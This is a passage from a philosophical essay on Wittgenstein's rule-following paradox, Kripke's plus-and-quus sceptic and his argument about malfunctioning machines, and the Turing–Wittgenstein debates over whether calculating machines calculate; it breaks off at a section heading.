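The problem begins in section 185 with a pupil who has learnt to write the natural numbers and is now learning to write other series on orders such as "+2". His teacher has given him exercises and tests up to 1000. When she tells him to continue the +2 series beyond that, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She protests, and he points to what he has written and says, "But I went on in the same way." Repeating the old examples won't help, because he got them all right. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "+2" as we would understand an order to add 2 until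 he reaches 1000, then 4 until he reaches 2000, then 6 until he reaches 3000, and so on. Wittgenstein compares him to a person who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

The teacher will say that she meant him to write 1002. Wittgenstein doesn't doubt it, but he denies that she must have thought of that step when she gave the order, and she certainly didn't think of all the later ones. "I already knew that he should write 1002" means something like "If you had asked me, I should have said 1002". He compares this with saying that one would have jumped in after a man if he had fallen into the water at that moment, which may be true of someone who never thought about the water. When we are tempted to add that in meaning the order the teacher's mind flew ahead and took all the steps before the pupil did, we are thinking of her mind as a machine-as-symbol.

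The formula doesn't determine its later steps by itself either. Wittgenstein describes two ordinary uses of "The formula determines the steps". It may mean that training leads people to work out the same value of *y* from *y* = *x*² for the same *x*. Or it may distinguish formulas such as *y* = *x*² from formulas such as *y* ≠ *x*², which leave the value of *y* open. Both uses are harmless, but neither settles what the pupil should write after 1000 if he understands the formula in his own way.

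Turing and Wittgenstein touched on this in the 1939 lectures. Livingston, in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the 'Finitude' of Language*, quotes an exchange in which Wittgenstein asked how many numerals his listeners had learnt to write down. Turing said that if he were not there he would answer ℵ₀ (aleph-null, the number of all the counting numbers). Wittgenstein entirely agreed, but said this didn't mean Turing had learnt to write down an enormous number. Livingston concludes that Wittgenstein was not a finitist, meaning he didn't think our ability stops at the numerals somebody will actually write. Wittgenstein accepted that the ability has no limit but objected to picturing it as an endless stock of numerals.

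If the pupil can misunderstand an order, he can also misunderstand an explanation of it. In section 198 Wittgenstein writes that "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". This leads to the paradox of section 201, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any course of action agrees with the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another. There would then be neither agreement nor conflict.

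People who feel that a rule must settle every step in advance often imagine rails laid to infinity, with the first few terms of the series as the visible stretch. Wittgenstein says this picture was meant to show the difference between causal and logical determination, but he calls it a mythological description of how we use a rule. Real rails rust and buckle, so rails that never could would be another machine-as-symbol, which the traveller would have to know how to read.

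### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke made this paradox famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" and suspected that Wittgenstein would not have approved of many of his formulations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains the argument in detail.

Imagine a woman who has so far added only numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she used it in the past, she should answer 5. Perhaps, he says, she used to mean not addition but another function, which he calls "quus":

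*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

All her past answers fit both functions.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 40 and 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and he grants that the woman perfectly remembers everything she has done and thought. He questions what she meant. If she meant addition, some fact about her must make this so, and that fact must also show why she ought to answer 125, not just why she does. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, stresses that the sceptic seems bizarre because nobody seriously wonders whether she used to mean quus.

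The woman may reply that she learnt to add by counting. To add two numbers, she counted out two heaps of marbles, put them together and counted them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant something that agrees with counting for small heaps but not for large ones. The sceptic can reinterpret any instruction she quotes to herself in the same way.

She may say instead that she meant addition because she was disposed to give sums as answers, even to questions that nobody asked. Kripke raises three objections. First, her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and many functions agree with addition up to that point and differ from it afterwards. Imagining her with a bigger brain and a longer life doesn't help, since she might go mad or start adding like the odd pupil. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If a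 man regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7, we want to say that he adds badly, but if his dispositions fix what he means, he is correctly computing some other function. Third, a disposition shows what she will say, not what she should say. Kripke thought almost all the other objections came down to this one, and it also applies to the proposal that the sense of a piano roll is its effect.

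### A machine that fell from the sky

The woman could build a machine to carry out her intentions and say that by "plus" she means whatever function it computes. The machine may seem more reliable than a person, who can get tired or change her mind. Kripke answered this proposal in a long footnote that cites Wittgenstein's remarks on ideal and real machines, and he developed the answer in a lecture in Austria in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, works from a transcript of the lecture and points out that Kripke was speaking there for himself, not for Wittgenstein.

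Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. In Hilary Putnam's 1967 version, mental states are like the states of a computer running a program. A mechanical adder carries the one by turning a gear and an electronic adder does so by sending a pulse, so carrying the one can't be the same thing as either. Similarly, doing a sum in one's head would be running a certain program on the brain, and a creature with a different sort of brain could run it too.

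Something has to make a program a program for multiplying rather than for something else. It might be that the program gives the product of any two numbers, but a device with a fixed amount of storage can't do that. Kripke spent a good part of the lecture showing that such devices can add but can't multiply. A Turing machine can multiply any two numbers because it has as much tape as it needs, but Kripke thought we should call it a Turing program, since it is abstract. The physical machines that run it have limited storage, sometimes make errors, and eventually break.

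The right answers that a physical machine gives before it breaks fit more than one function. One is what Burgess calls "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if both are less than *N* and zero otherwise, where *N* is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. We want to rule out nultiplication by saying that the machine would have given the product of any two numbers if it hadn't run out of resources or malfunctioned.

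Burgess considers Kripke's reply to this the most important step in the argument. A thing malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and malfunctioning is not a physical property. We can perhaps find out by physical examination whether the machine has departed from program *T* and whether it has departed from program *T′*, but not which of the two it was supposed to run.

We rarely notice this, because we know who makes our calculators and why. Suppose instead that a box with keys and a display fell from the sky, and that it shows 5 when we enter 68 + 57. It could be a faulty adder or a quus machine that is working correctly. An answer of 125 wouldn't settle the matter, since a faulty quus machine could show that too. We might follow every wheel and explain why each figure came up without learning which kind of machine it was. If we found the makers, we could ask them, but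 then we would be relying on what people meant, which the machine was supposed to explain. The brain is a harder case because it had no makers, and Burgess remarks that if a god did design it, the program has not been revealed to us.

An engineer who opened the box and found no part that compares numbers with 57 could reasonably conclude that it was never a quus machine. Opening the box doesn't settle how to describe the limits that every machine has, though. An old car's mileage counter with six wheels goes from 999,999 to 000,000. We say that it has run out of wheels, but somebody could also call the same wheels a perfect device for a kind of addition that mathematicians use, in which a million counts as zero.

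Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that the usual account of how a physical system computes a function needs only a small and natural addition to escape the charge of circularity. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, by contrast, regards Kripke's refutation as a corollary of the case against dispositions. If so, the argument about machines is only as strong as that case, which some people will find weak because physicists can say without circularity how a ball would roll if there were no friction. But physicists don't regard friction as a fault in the ball or think that the ball ought to roll for ever. By idealising, we may be able to work out what a machine would do with more wheels, but that doesn't make its actual result an error.

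Burgess sees two gaps in Kripke's case. First, he can't see how the argument would apply to functionalists who don't mention programs and instead identify a state such as pain by its typical causes and effects. Second, followers of the philosopher David Lewis hold that some distinctions exist in nature regardless of what we do. If so, our few sums could be enough to pick out addition, just as a light tap can split a crystal along a plane that was already there. Burgess says he can only stare at this suggestion in disbelief. It would at least answer the sceptic, but it requires claiming that plus is a more natural function than quus, independently of us.

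### Purposes and causes

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Ruth Millikan accepts that dispositions can't explain the difference between right and wrong answers, but she thinks purposes can. On her account, to mean addition is to have the purpose of following a certain rule, and an error is a failure to achieve that purpose. The purpose can't always be something we express to ourselves, since we would need a further rule for understanding the expression. She concludes that our basic purposes are unexpressed and biological.

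Millikan's example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after passing females, turning to meet them further along their path. Because a female flies at about 8 metres a second and comes into his view at about 0.7 metres, the right turn depends only on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it moves. The turn equals the angle of the image from the centre, minus a tenth of its angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. The fly responds the same way to dried peas and flying blocks of wood. He surely doesn't calculate with this rule, but he has a mechanism that spread among hoverflies because it made their ancestors conform to the rule and so find mates. Millikan calls conforming to the rule one of his biological purposes, so a male that turned the wrong way would fail at a purpose even though nobody had set it for him.

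The sceptic can propose a deviant version of this rule too. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe Millikan's "quoverfly" rule, under which the fly is supposed to make the usual turn except within a small range of speeds that no fly has ever met, where he is supposed to destroy himself. The rule fits every successful chase so far. Millikan answers that agreement with this rule doesn't explain why hoverflies caught females. In the same way, following quus doesn't explain why our ancestors got on in the world.

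Millikan's reply is the most promising, because it finds a standard that behaviour can fall short of without relying on anyone's intentions. It would also explain why the box from the sky is a bad model for the brain, since the box lacks the brain's long history. But at speeds no fly has met, the ordinary rule has helped flies no more than the bent one has. Millikan has to say that the ordinary rule explains the ancestors' success and the bent one doesn't, presumably because biologists don't put pointless exceptions into their explanations. Kripke had already considered the idea that we mean addition because it is the simplest hypothesis, and he worried that any human measure of simplicity would itself need interpreting.

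Burgess doubts that there are biological purposes at all. He thinks a follower of Darwin may say that the heart pumps blood, but not that it is for pumping blood. Millikan can accept much of this, because by "purpose" she means only what an organ did in the past that explains why it spread. Her account is harder to extend to arithmetic, which is far too recent to have evolved. She argues that learning can create new biological purposes. A newly hatched chick has to learn which hen is its mother, yet when it follows her it does what it evolved to do. It is less clear whether anything similar explains why I ought to write 125, because a convenient mistake in a society's arithmetic tables would still be a mistake even if the society did well with it for centuries.

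Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking uses an inner code, tried to explain meaning without appealing to purposes. As Raleigh notes, Fodor knew that the code didn't explain its own meaning, so he added a theory of asymmetric causal dependence. Suppose a man sees a horse on a dark night and thinks "cow". Horses and cows both cause this thought in him, so it might seem to mean "cow or horse". Fodor answers that horses cause it only because cows do. If cows stopped causing it, horses would too, but cows could go on causing it even if horses stopped. So the thought means "cow", and the man has mistaken the horse for a cow.

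The theory accounts for error in purely causal terms, which an appeal to effects alone couldn't do for the pianola. But Kripke's example is addition, and numbers don't cause anything, so the theory can't explain answering 5 instead of 125 the way it explains mistaking a horse for a cow in the dark. Raleigh argues more generally that causal accounts seem unable to explain how we think about abstract objects or things in the future.

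### Did Wittgenstein agree with the sceptic?

Kripke thought Wittgenstein accepted the sceptic's result and then made it harmless. No fact about the woman makes it true that she meant addition, but we are entitled to say she did if her answers agree with ours often enough. Talking this way is useful to us, for instance when we buy apples from her.

Many readers object that Kripke stopped too early in section 201. Right after stating the paradox, Wittgenstein writes that it involves a misunderstanding. We gave one interpretation after another, as if each satisfied us until we thought of the next. He thinks this shows that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*", and that we see it in what people call obeying the rule, or going against it, in actual cases.

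Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued in 1984 that Wittgenstein, who found scepticism nonsensical, would hardly have built his book around a sceptical problem and then accepted it. They also denied that the problem was a form of scepticism. An ordinary sceptic doubts whether we can know what someone means, whereas Kripke's sceptic says there is nothing to know. They called this "conceptual nihilism", which refutes itself because if no words mean anything, neither do the sceptic's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes John McDowell's reply of the same year. McDowell thinks Kripke correctly saw that interpretations can't settle what a rule requires, but missed Wittgenstein's conclusion that understanding a rule doesn't usually involve interpreting it. A walker who has grown up with signposts goes where the sign points because he has learnt a custom, without first interpreting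 the sign.

The text supports them, and Kripke's disclaimers suggest that he would not have been shocked. It is less certain that they answer the sceptic, who can ask whether the custom the woman learnt was adding or quadding, since everything her community has done so far fits both. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a community's dispositions are as finite as one person's. McDowell can reply that we already know the custom is adding, and that nothing obliges us to describe it in terms that leave this open and then infer that it is adding.

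Crispin Wright gives an example that makes this reply look less like a refusal to argue. A landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land. His intention covers endlessly many possible people and dates that he has never thought about, and nobody finds this mysterious. Kripke objected that a finite mind could not contain a state with endless consequences, but Wright thinks intentions are such states. He admits that we still need to explain how the landowner knows his own intentions without observing himself.

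If McDowell or Wright is right, the woman didn't need a machine to prove that she meant addition. An inner mechanism would not have helped her anyway, because someone would have had to decide which of its movements were correct.

### A warning about Turing's model

Floyd thinks that Kripke and Putnam encouraged people to misread the remarks about the machine. On her account in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, Wittgenstein is responding to Turing's 1936 paper in sections 193 and 194, not attacking functionalism. Turing had taken what people do by rote when they calculate and presented it as the operations of a machine. Wittgenstein had used the same technique with his reading machines, and would later write that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate". He recognised how powerful the technique was and was warning his readers not to misuse it.

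Floyd describes the misuse as attributing to the model what we do ourselves. People write down a table, agree on how to use it and correct one another's slips, then imagine that the steps follow from the table regardless of what anyone does. Her example is the decimal expansion of π, 3.14159…, which we can see either as the start of a procedure for producing digits or as part of an endless list that somehow already exists. Mathematicians have good reasons for using the second picture, and Floyd doesn't think Wittgenstein wanted to forbid it. She identifies the "shadow" of section 194 with such a finished list, and thinks he objected only to treating the list as more basic than the procedures.

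The remarks could be a response to Turing, since Floyd has shown that the first draft of section 193 followed the summer discussions with Turing and Watson. But her claim that they are "definitely" a response to him goes further than the evidence. Ray Monk discussed her work in a 2017 lecture and remained unconvinced. Sections 193 and 194 mention pins, sockets, bending and melting, but not a tape or a table of instructions. The pianola had raised much the same problem before Turing wrote his paper. Floyd notes that Wittgenstein had studied the engineer Franz Reuleaux as a student and knew that pictures of machines could both explain how they work and create illusions about it. His training would be enough to explain where the example came from, though talking to Turing may well have shown him how to use it.

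Floyd's claim about functionalism is stronger. Nothing in these sections implies that the brain couldn't run a program, and Wittgenstein usually concludes that the tempting sentences are all right if we don't misunderstand them. But even if Floyd is right about what Wittgenstein was doing, Kripke can still be right about functionalism, because he put forward his 1984 argument as his own. He needed only the contrast between an ideal machine and a real one, and added the point about malfunction himself.

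The conflict with Putnam is more fundamental. According to Floyd, Putnam assumed from the early 1960s that a Turing machine was meant to model how the human mind searches by trial and error, and he kept this view long after he gave up functionalism. In his last conversation with Floyd, he still thought of the machine as a model "built for an alien". If Turing began from people who follow shared instructions with pencil and paper, then using his machine to explain how people manage to follow instructions reverses his comparison.

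That is not a fallacy, since a model can begin as a description of one thing and turn out to explain another. A functionalist may propose that a person's brain passes from state to state as some table specifies, and experiments could support him. But real brains, like real gears, will sometimes do something else. He can then say either that the brain made an error or that he has the wrong table, and to choose he needs to know what the person was trying to calculate.

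## The calculating machine that came into being by accident

In Part V of the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, which he wrote during the Second World War, Wittgenstein asks, "Does a calculating machine calculate?" He imagines a case in which nobody is trying to calculate anything. A machine that "had come into existence by accident" produces the product of 25 and 20 when someone accidentally presses its knobs or an animal walks over it.

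We can suppose that this machine works as well as one from a shop, and that it would have shown 520 if the animal had trodden on 26 and 20. This makes it different from a cloud that drifts into the shape of "500". Wittgenstein doesn't mention the difference, although it is probably the best reason for saying that the machine calculates. He even uses the word he is questioning when he writes that the machine "calculates" the product.

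His answer is that "it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also employed in *mufti*". Mufti is the plain clothes a soldier wears off duty, and here it means use outside sums and multiplication tables, as when numerals appear on price tags, train tickets and recipes. He writes that this use outside mathematics is what "makes the sign-game into mathematics". Nobody uses the accidental machine's figures for anything, so by this standard the marks it has shown are not a calculation. But Wittgenstein introduces the thought with "I want to say" and never answers his question with a plain no.

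He compares the case with logical inference. Someone who moves chairs from rows into a circle has not drawn a conclusion if the arrangements have no role in language apart from the move. But if a club used rows to announce a lecture and a circle to announce a discussion, and a discussion followed every lecture, a caretaker who changed the rows to a circle might be drawing a conclusion.

### What 25 × 20 = 500 allows people to do

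In *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI*, Shanker explains the use in mufti with an example about money. If a woman owns 25 shares in a company and each trades at $20, she has $500 invested in it. If someone asks us to justify this, we answer that 25 × 20 = 500 rather than counting her share certificates. Someone who used the equation only as a wallpaper motif, because he liked how it looked, would not be entitled to conclude anything about the shares from it.

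The equation also entitles us to reject some of what people tell us. Suppose a hall is meant to have 25 rows of 20 chairs and the caretaker counts 497. We conclude that he has miscounted or that some row is short, not that 25 × 20 was 497 this time. We could not use the equation to judge counts in this way if it were a summary of the counts people had made so far.

A sum need not have a use of this kind itself, because Wittgenstein requires only that its signs are *also* employed elsewhere. A schoolboy who multiplies 347 by 89 for homework and throws the page away uses the same numerals as the caretaker, and so do number theorists who prove theorems about numbers far too large to count anything with. Parts of set theory are harder for him to account for, because their signs hardly ever appear outside mathematics, and mathematicians notice no boundary where their subject turns into a game.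 In a passage that Lupacchini quotes, Wittgenstein admits that "'Mathematics' is not a sharply delimited concept".

The demand for outside use can be reconciled with Wittgenstein's view that mathematical truth is purely syntactical, meaning that it depends on rules for combining signs and not on objects that the signs refer to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics*, he held this view from the *Tractatus* until at least 1944. The rules for numerals may be enough to settle that 25 × 20 is 500, while the use of numerals in shops and halls settles whether the people who follow those rules are doing arithmetic or playing a game. He told his 1939 class that chess is a game because it has no obvious application.

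### Results and correct results

Shanker concludes from the accidental machine that the concept of calculation can't be separated from its normativity. A clerk who writes 490 for 25 × 20 has made a mistake, whether or not anyone notices. The machine's parts move as their causes make them move, and that would be just as true if the display had shown 490. On this account, a mechanism only produces results, which become correct or incorrect because people use them as answers. So the phrase "mechanical calculation" describes what people do with a device, as when an accountant copies a figure from the display into the books.

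Shanker says that Wittgenstein seems to deny the one part of Turing's argument that nobody has ever questioned, that recursive functions are mechanically calculable. Recursive functions are, roughly, those whose values can be worked out step by step from fixed rules, as in multiplication. But the conflict is milder than it sounds, because "mechanical" is a technical term in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a synonym for "effective", so a logician can call multiplication mechanical without settling whether an actual mechanism calculates. Wittgenstein could accept every theorem in Turing's paper and still ask that question.

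The argument from normativity can't rest on causes alone, since nerves and muscles also cause the clerk's hand to move. A physiologist could explain how the hand came to write 490 without using the word "mistake", yet the clerk was calculating. Shanker needs to identify something that the clerk has and the machine lacks. The most likely candidates are things that go with doing the sum, such as checking it, explaining it to a customer and knowing what the bill is for.

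Wittgenstein seems to have seen that a human being could lack these things too. In the remark after the one about the accidental machine, he imagines a person who might otherwise be an imbecile but has been trained to read through the proofs of a logical system, nod after every correct step, and shake his head and stop at a mistake. His nods are as reliable as the machine's display, and if we hesitate to say that he understands the proofs, the reason can't be that he isn't human.

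Raleigh takes these passages to show that manipulating signs according to rules is not enough for thinking or calculating, whether a person or a machine does it. But he believes Wittgenstein left open the possibility that a machine could calculate, as well as think, in the right surroundings.

### Calculators found in nature

Wittgenstein soon imagines calculating machines that do have users. These machines occur in nature, and nobody can pierce their casings. People use them much as we use calculation, for instance to make predictions, but know nothing of calculating. For them, "manipulating these queer objects is experimenting".

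Suppose these people can count but can't multiply, and they plant their fields in rows. They have noticed that if they press the signs for the number of rows and the number of plants in each row, the box shows how many plants they will count in the whole field. One day they enter 25 and 20, the box shows 490, and they count 500 plants. They will say that the box has failed, as we might say of a barometer that pointed to "fair" on a wet day. We would have known from the figures alone that 490 was wrong, before anyone counted the plants.

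Wittgenstein writes that these people "lack concepts which we have", and asks what takes their place. The farmers in the fields example have the idea of a reliable box in place of the idea of a correct answer. The example also makes his earlier remark more precise. People plan their harvests by the figures on these boxes, so the figures have a use outside mathematics, yet he says the people are experimenting. Use outside mathematics is therefore not enough, and people must also treat the figures as a standard that a count can fail to meet.

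There is no sharp boundary here. After some generations the farmers might trust the boxes so much that they told anyone whose count disagreed to count again. They would then be using the boxes much as we use arithmetic. They couldn't work out the figures themselves, but many people who own calculators can't do long division either, so it would be hard to say what the farmers still lacked.

The people with the sealed boxes might also remind us of mathematicians who rely on a computer for a calculation too long to check by hand, since both enter something and accept what appears. But the mathematicians know what the program is meant to calculate, and they would treat a wrong output as an error in the program, not as a discovery about numbers.

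Wittgenstein also compares the calculating machine to a mechanism whose movement we can see as a proof in geometry. A child who turns the handle moves the same parts as a teacher using the mechanism to demonstrate the theorem, but we would not normally say that the child is proving anything.

### Turing and the archive

Wittgenstein had already written in the *Tractatus*, "Calculation is not an experiment." In his 1939 Cambridge lectures he defended this view against Turing, who suggested that one could regard a multiplication as an experiment. According to the publisher of *Wittgenstein's Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge, 1939*, Wittgenstein taught these classes without notes from a chair in the middle of the room, sometimes falling silent for minutes, and questioned the listeners who sat around him on chairs or on the floor.

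Wittgenstein asked how the result of a calculation could be the result of an experiment. We can experiment on people who calculate. A psychologist might tell thirty children to multiply 25 by 20 and find that 27 of them write 500. This result is about the children and shows whether they follow the rules. The psychologist can't discover from the experiment that the answer is 500, because she needs the answer to mark their work. Wittgenstein said that in a calculation we have already fixed what we call obeying the rules, and this is why the result is right or wrong.

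Turing then made his comparison more exact. In physics, he said, one tells a man to put certain weights in the pan of a balance and see which way the lever swings, and in mathematics one tells him to look up certain figures in a table and see what the result is. Wittgenstein agreed that the two seemed very similar, but asked what the similarity was. According to Lupacchini's quotation from the lectures, Turing answered, "In both cases one wants to see what will happen in the end".

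Turing's view is attractive because somebody who starts a long multiplication doesn't know what he will get, and he finds out by doing it. Wittgenstein replied that an interest in the outcome isn't enough to make something an experiment. One difference between a calculation and an experiment shows up when we repeat them. If a physicist sets up the same conditions again and the lever swings the other way, he has repeated the experiment and made a discovery. But if a clerk multiplies 25 by 20 again and gets 490, he has failed to repeat the calculation, because the result is part of what counts as doing the same multiplication.

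Wittgenstein proposed that we can put a finished calculation into an archive of measurements. The comparison suggests something like the metal bar near Paris that used to define the metre. People kept the bar to judge other measurements by, not as a record of something that had once turned out to be a metre long. In the same way, we can use 25 × 20 = 500 to judge the caretaker's report of 497 chairs.

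Turing pointed out that there is no end to the multiplications one can do and asked, "when I do a multiplication which is not in your archives, what then?" If 500 is correct because it is in the archives, it is unclear what makes a product correct if nobody has ever put it there. Wittgenstein replied, "Well, what then?" and compared this to counting to a number that no one had counted to before.

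He then considered saying that everyone who does a new multiplication makes a new rule, but asked what the point of multiplying would then be. Turing said that if we needed multiplications only up to 10, we could put them all in the archive, but that our actual situation was quite different. Wittgenstein agreed that the cases were different and that it was important to see this.

So Wittgenstein changed the contents of the archive to a general rule and a few examples. We may or may not file a new multiplication, but "the fact is that we recognize it." Probably nobody has ever filed 4,371 × 862, but anyone who has learnt long multiplication can work out that it is 3,767,802, and will regard this as the answer and not as a proposal for one. He thought it made no difference whether the number of such examples was finite.

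"We recognize it" explains little. Turing could have answered that a physicist also recognises which way a lever has swung, and the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000 thought he recognised the next number. Wittgenstein's answer to the physicist is that someone who sees the lever swing learns what this balance did, while a clerk who works out a new product acquires something he can use to correct other people. The pupil is a harder case for Wittgenstein, because the pupil also wants to correct other people.

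The two men later disagreed in a similar way about chess. Turing said that people can make predictions from the mathematical theory of chess. Wittgenstein agreed, but said that the pure mathematics itself contains no predictions. For example, theory shows that a king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king. We can predict from this that nobody will do it against an opponent who avoids mistakes. If somebody seems to have done it, we look for the opponent's mistake or an illegal move rather than change the theory.

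### Agreement in results

The pupil who wrote 1004 fails to persuade his teacher, and Wittgenstein came to think that such failures matter a great deal. Elsewhere in the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, he says that a proof is a picture that needs ratification, and that we ratify it when we work over it. He then asks whether there would still be calculation if one person ratified the picture, another didn't, and they could not reach an understanding. He answers that "the agreement of ratifications" makes it calculation, and he calls this agreement a precondition of our language-game.

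Suppose twelve clerks multiply 25 by 20 and get twelve different numbers. Each checks his own answer and confirms it, and none can find a mistake in anyone else's. If calculating were an experiment, Lupacchini explains, we would have to accept these results and report that this calculation doesn't always yield the same number. Wittgenstein thinks the clerks' procedure might be even more interesting than ours, but that they would no longer be calculating. Nobody could use such figures to write a bill or share out a harvest.

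This doesn't make the majority right. If thirty children all forget to carry the one, they will all write 400 and all be wrong, because they have departed from the shared technique they were trying to use. In the 1939 lectures Wittgenstein said that the truths of logic depend on a "consensus of action", on our acting and counting in the same way, and that opinion is not involved. Without this consensus there would be no multiplication to get right or wrong, but given it, one careful child can be right when the rest of the class is wrong.

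People have to decide which machines calculate correctly, even though calculators from different makers hardly ever disagree and so seem to satisfy the requirement better than people do. In 1994 Intel offered to replace Pentium chips that divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. The faulty chips all gave the same wrong answer, and nobody took this as a reason to change arithmetic. Comparing them with sound chips exposed the fault just as well as pencil and paper did, but people had to decide which chips were sound.

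Turing's own work may also rely on agreement. Dresner, in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, suggests that Turing's thesis identifies the computable functions by patterns of human action that different people can follow and check. On this reading, the need for agreement also explains why Turing allowed his human computer only a finite number of symbols. With infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that two clerks could not be sure of reading the same one. If Dresner is right, Turing and Wittgenstein were closer than their argument about experiments suggests.

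### Machines built to be used

An obvious reply to the example of the accidental calculator is that real calculators do not come into being by accident. In his 1950 paper, Turing described digital computers as machines intended to do whatever a human computer could do, so people design them for a purpose. A shop till shows a total, the customer pays it, and the manager compares it with the cash in the drawer. The till's figures are used outside mathematics, or "in mufti", as Wittgenstein put it, so his remark gives no reason to deny that the till calculates.

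Wittgenstein's example combines two accidents, since the machine comes into being by chance and its keys are pressed by chance. If a cat walked over the keys of an ordinary calculator in a shop, most people would say that the calculator had multiplied 25 by 20, though nobody wanted it to. And if someone found the accidental machine, tested it and started to write bills with it, it would be odd to say that it doesn't calculate while a factory-made one does. So neither accident matters much alone. Wittgenstein's example is persuasive because nobody in it has a use for the machine or its result.

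Nothing inside the machine changes when its finder begins to use it. We can no more say which was its first real calculation than Wittgenstein's trainer could say which was the first word his pupil read. It is natural to say that the machine had been calculating all along and nobody knew. Wittgenstein could allow this, as long as we notice that we talk this way only once we have a use for the machine.

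The reply about built machines creates a problem for those who want to explain human calculation. According to that reply, a till calculates because shopkeepers use it in their calculating, but a brain doesn't have users in this way. Someone who says that a woman can multiply because a mechanism in her brain multiplies can't add that the mechanism multiplies because of what she does with its results, since the explanation would then be circular. He might turn to something like Millikan's biological purposes, which need no user, but he would then have to show that they can account for arithmetic.

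A different reply is that computing doesn't require meaning. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, for example, holds that a physical system computes if it has the function of transforming its states by a rule that depends only on certain differences between them. On his account, the states can be made of anything and don't have to stand for anything. A device that sorts cards by their punched holes could compute in this sense even if the holes had no meaning.

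Wittgenstein need not object to this, since it uses "compute" in a technical sense, close to what he called a sign-game. A device could compute in this sense without doing arithmetic. The accidental machine may not even compute by Piccinini's standard, because it is hard to see what its function would be when nobody made it for a purpose and no history of selection gave it one.

### From strokes to numbers

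Turing defines computing in terms of marks, which raises the question of how the marks come to be about numbers. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, grants that Turing may have successfully analysed what it is to turn one string of marks into another by a mechanical procedure, but denies that Turing analysed what it is to compute a function of numbers. A string of strokes is not a number, and the same machine computes different functions depending on which numbers the strokes stand for.

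Rescorla's simplest example is a Turing machine that doubles the number of strokes on its tape. If it starts with three strokes, it finishes with six. He lists three popular ways of reading the strokes, all of which appear in textbooks.

| What the strokes stand for | Three strokes in | Six strokes out | Function computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* strokes stand for *n* | 3 | 6 | 2*n* |
| *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n* | 2 | 5 | 2*n* + 1 |
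| *n* + 1 strokes stand for *n* in the input, *n* strokes in the output | 2 | 6 | 2*n* + 2 |

These readings are harmless, since Turing machines can compute the same functions under all of them. But suppose we choose a stranger one, in which even numbers of strokes stand for the primes in order, so that no strokes mean 2, two mean 3, four mean 5 and six mean 7. Odd numbers of strokes stand for all the other numbers, so that one stroke means 0, three mean 1, five mean 4 and seven mean 6. In this notation, the small Turing machine that sorts odd from even also sorts primes from other numbers. The machine still only checks whether the number of strokes is even. The notation has already separated the primes from the other numbers, and nobody can read it without knowing which numbers are prime.

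Rescorla applies the same trick to a harder question. Logicians can give every sentence of arithmetic a code number and ask which numbers belong to sentences provable from the standard axioms, known as Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, no Turing machine can answer this for every number written in ordinary notation. But if even numbers of strokes stand for the provable sentences and odd numbers of strokes for everything else, the machine that tells odd from even gives the right answer every time.

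This is obviously cheating, but Turing's conditions do not rule it out. He limited how many symbols his human computer can recognise, how many states of mind matter and how far the computer's attention can move in one step. These conditions restrict how a person handles symbols but not what the symbols stand for. Rescorla therefore adds the condition that there must be a mechanical procedure for working out which number a given symbol denotes. He can use this condition to argue for the Church-Turing thesis, which he accepts, but not to analyse what it is to compute with numbers, because the condition already relies on the idea of computing a number from a symbol.

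Rescorla is not defending Wittgenstein, and his condition is much weaker than a requirement of use in mufti. A mathematician who never bought or counted anything could satisfy it, as long as he could in principle work out which numbers his symbols stood for. Rescorla also thinks that strings need no such interpretation, because a string of three strokes is by its nature something that three strokes on paper are an instance of. So the accidental machine might still compute a function from marks to marks.

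Whether the machine has multiplied is a further question. Someone who found it might read its figures in base eight, where each place is worth eight times the one to its right. The figures "25" and "20" then stand for twenty-one and sixteen, and their product, three hundred and thirty-six, is written "520". The display shows "500", which is wrong in base eight but right in base ten. If the machine also had keys for 8 and 9, and its other results were correct in base ten, the finder would have an excellent reason to read it that way, namely that he could then use it to multiply.

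## Turing's machines as humans who calculate

Turing arrived at the machines in his 1936 paper by describing a person doing sums, whereas nobody designed the accidental calculating machine or modelled it on a clerk. In his entry of 30 July 1947, Wittgenstein wrote that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate". The wording seems backwards, because Turing had described the person as a machine, and one would expect Wittgenstein to complain that Turing's humans are machines.

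Some readers take the sentence as a criticism of Turing, and others take it as praise or as a reminder of something the two men agreed on. Which reading is right depends on the role the person plays in Turing's argument, in section 9 of the paper.

### A clerk with squared paper

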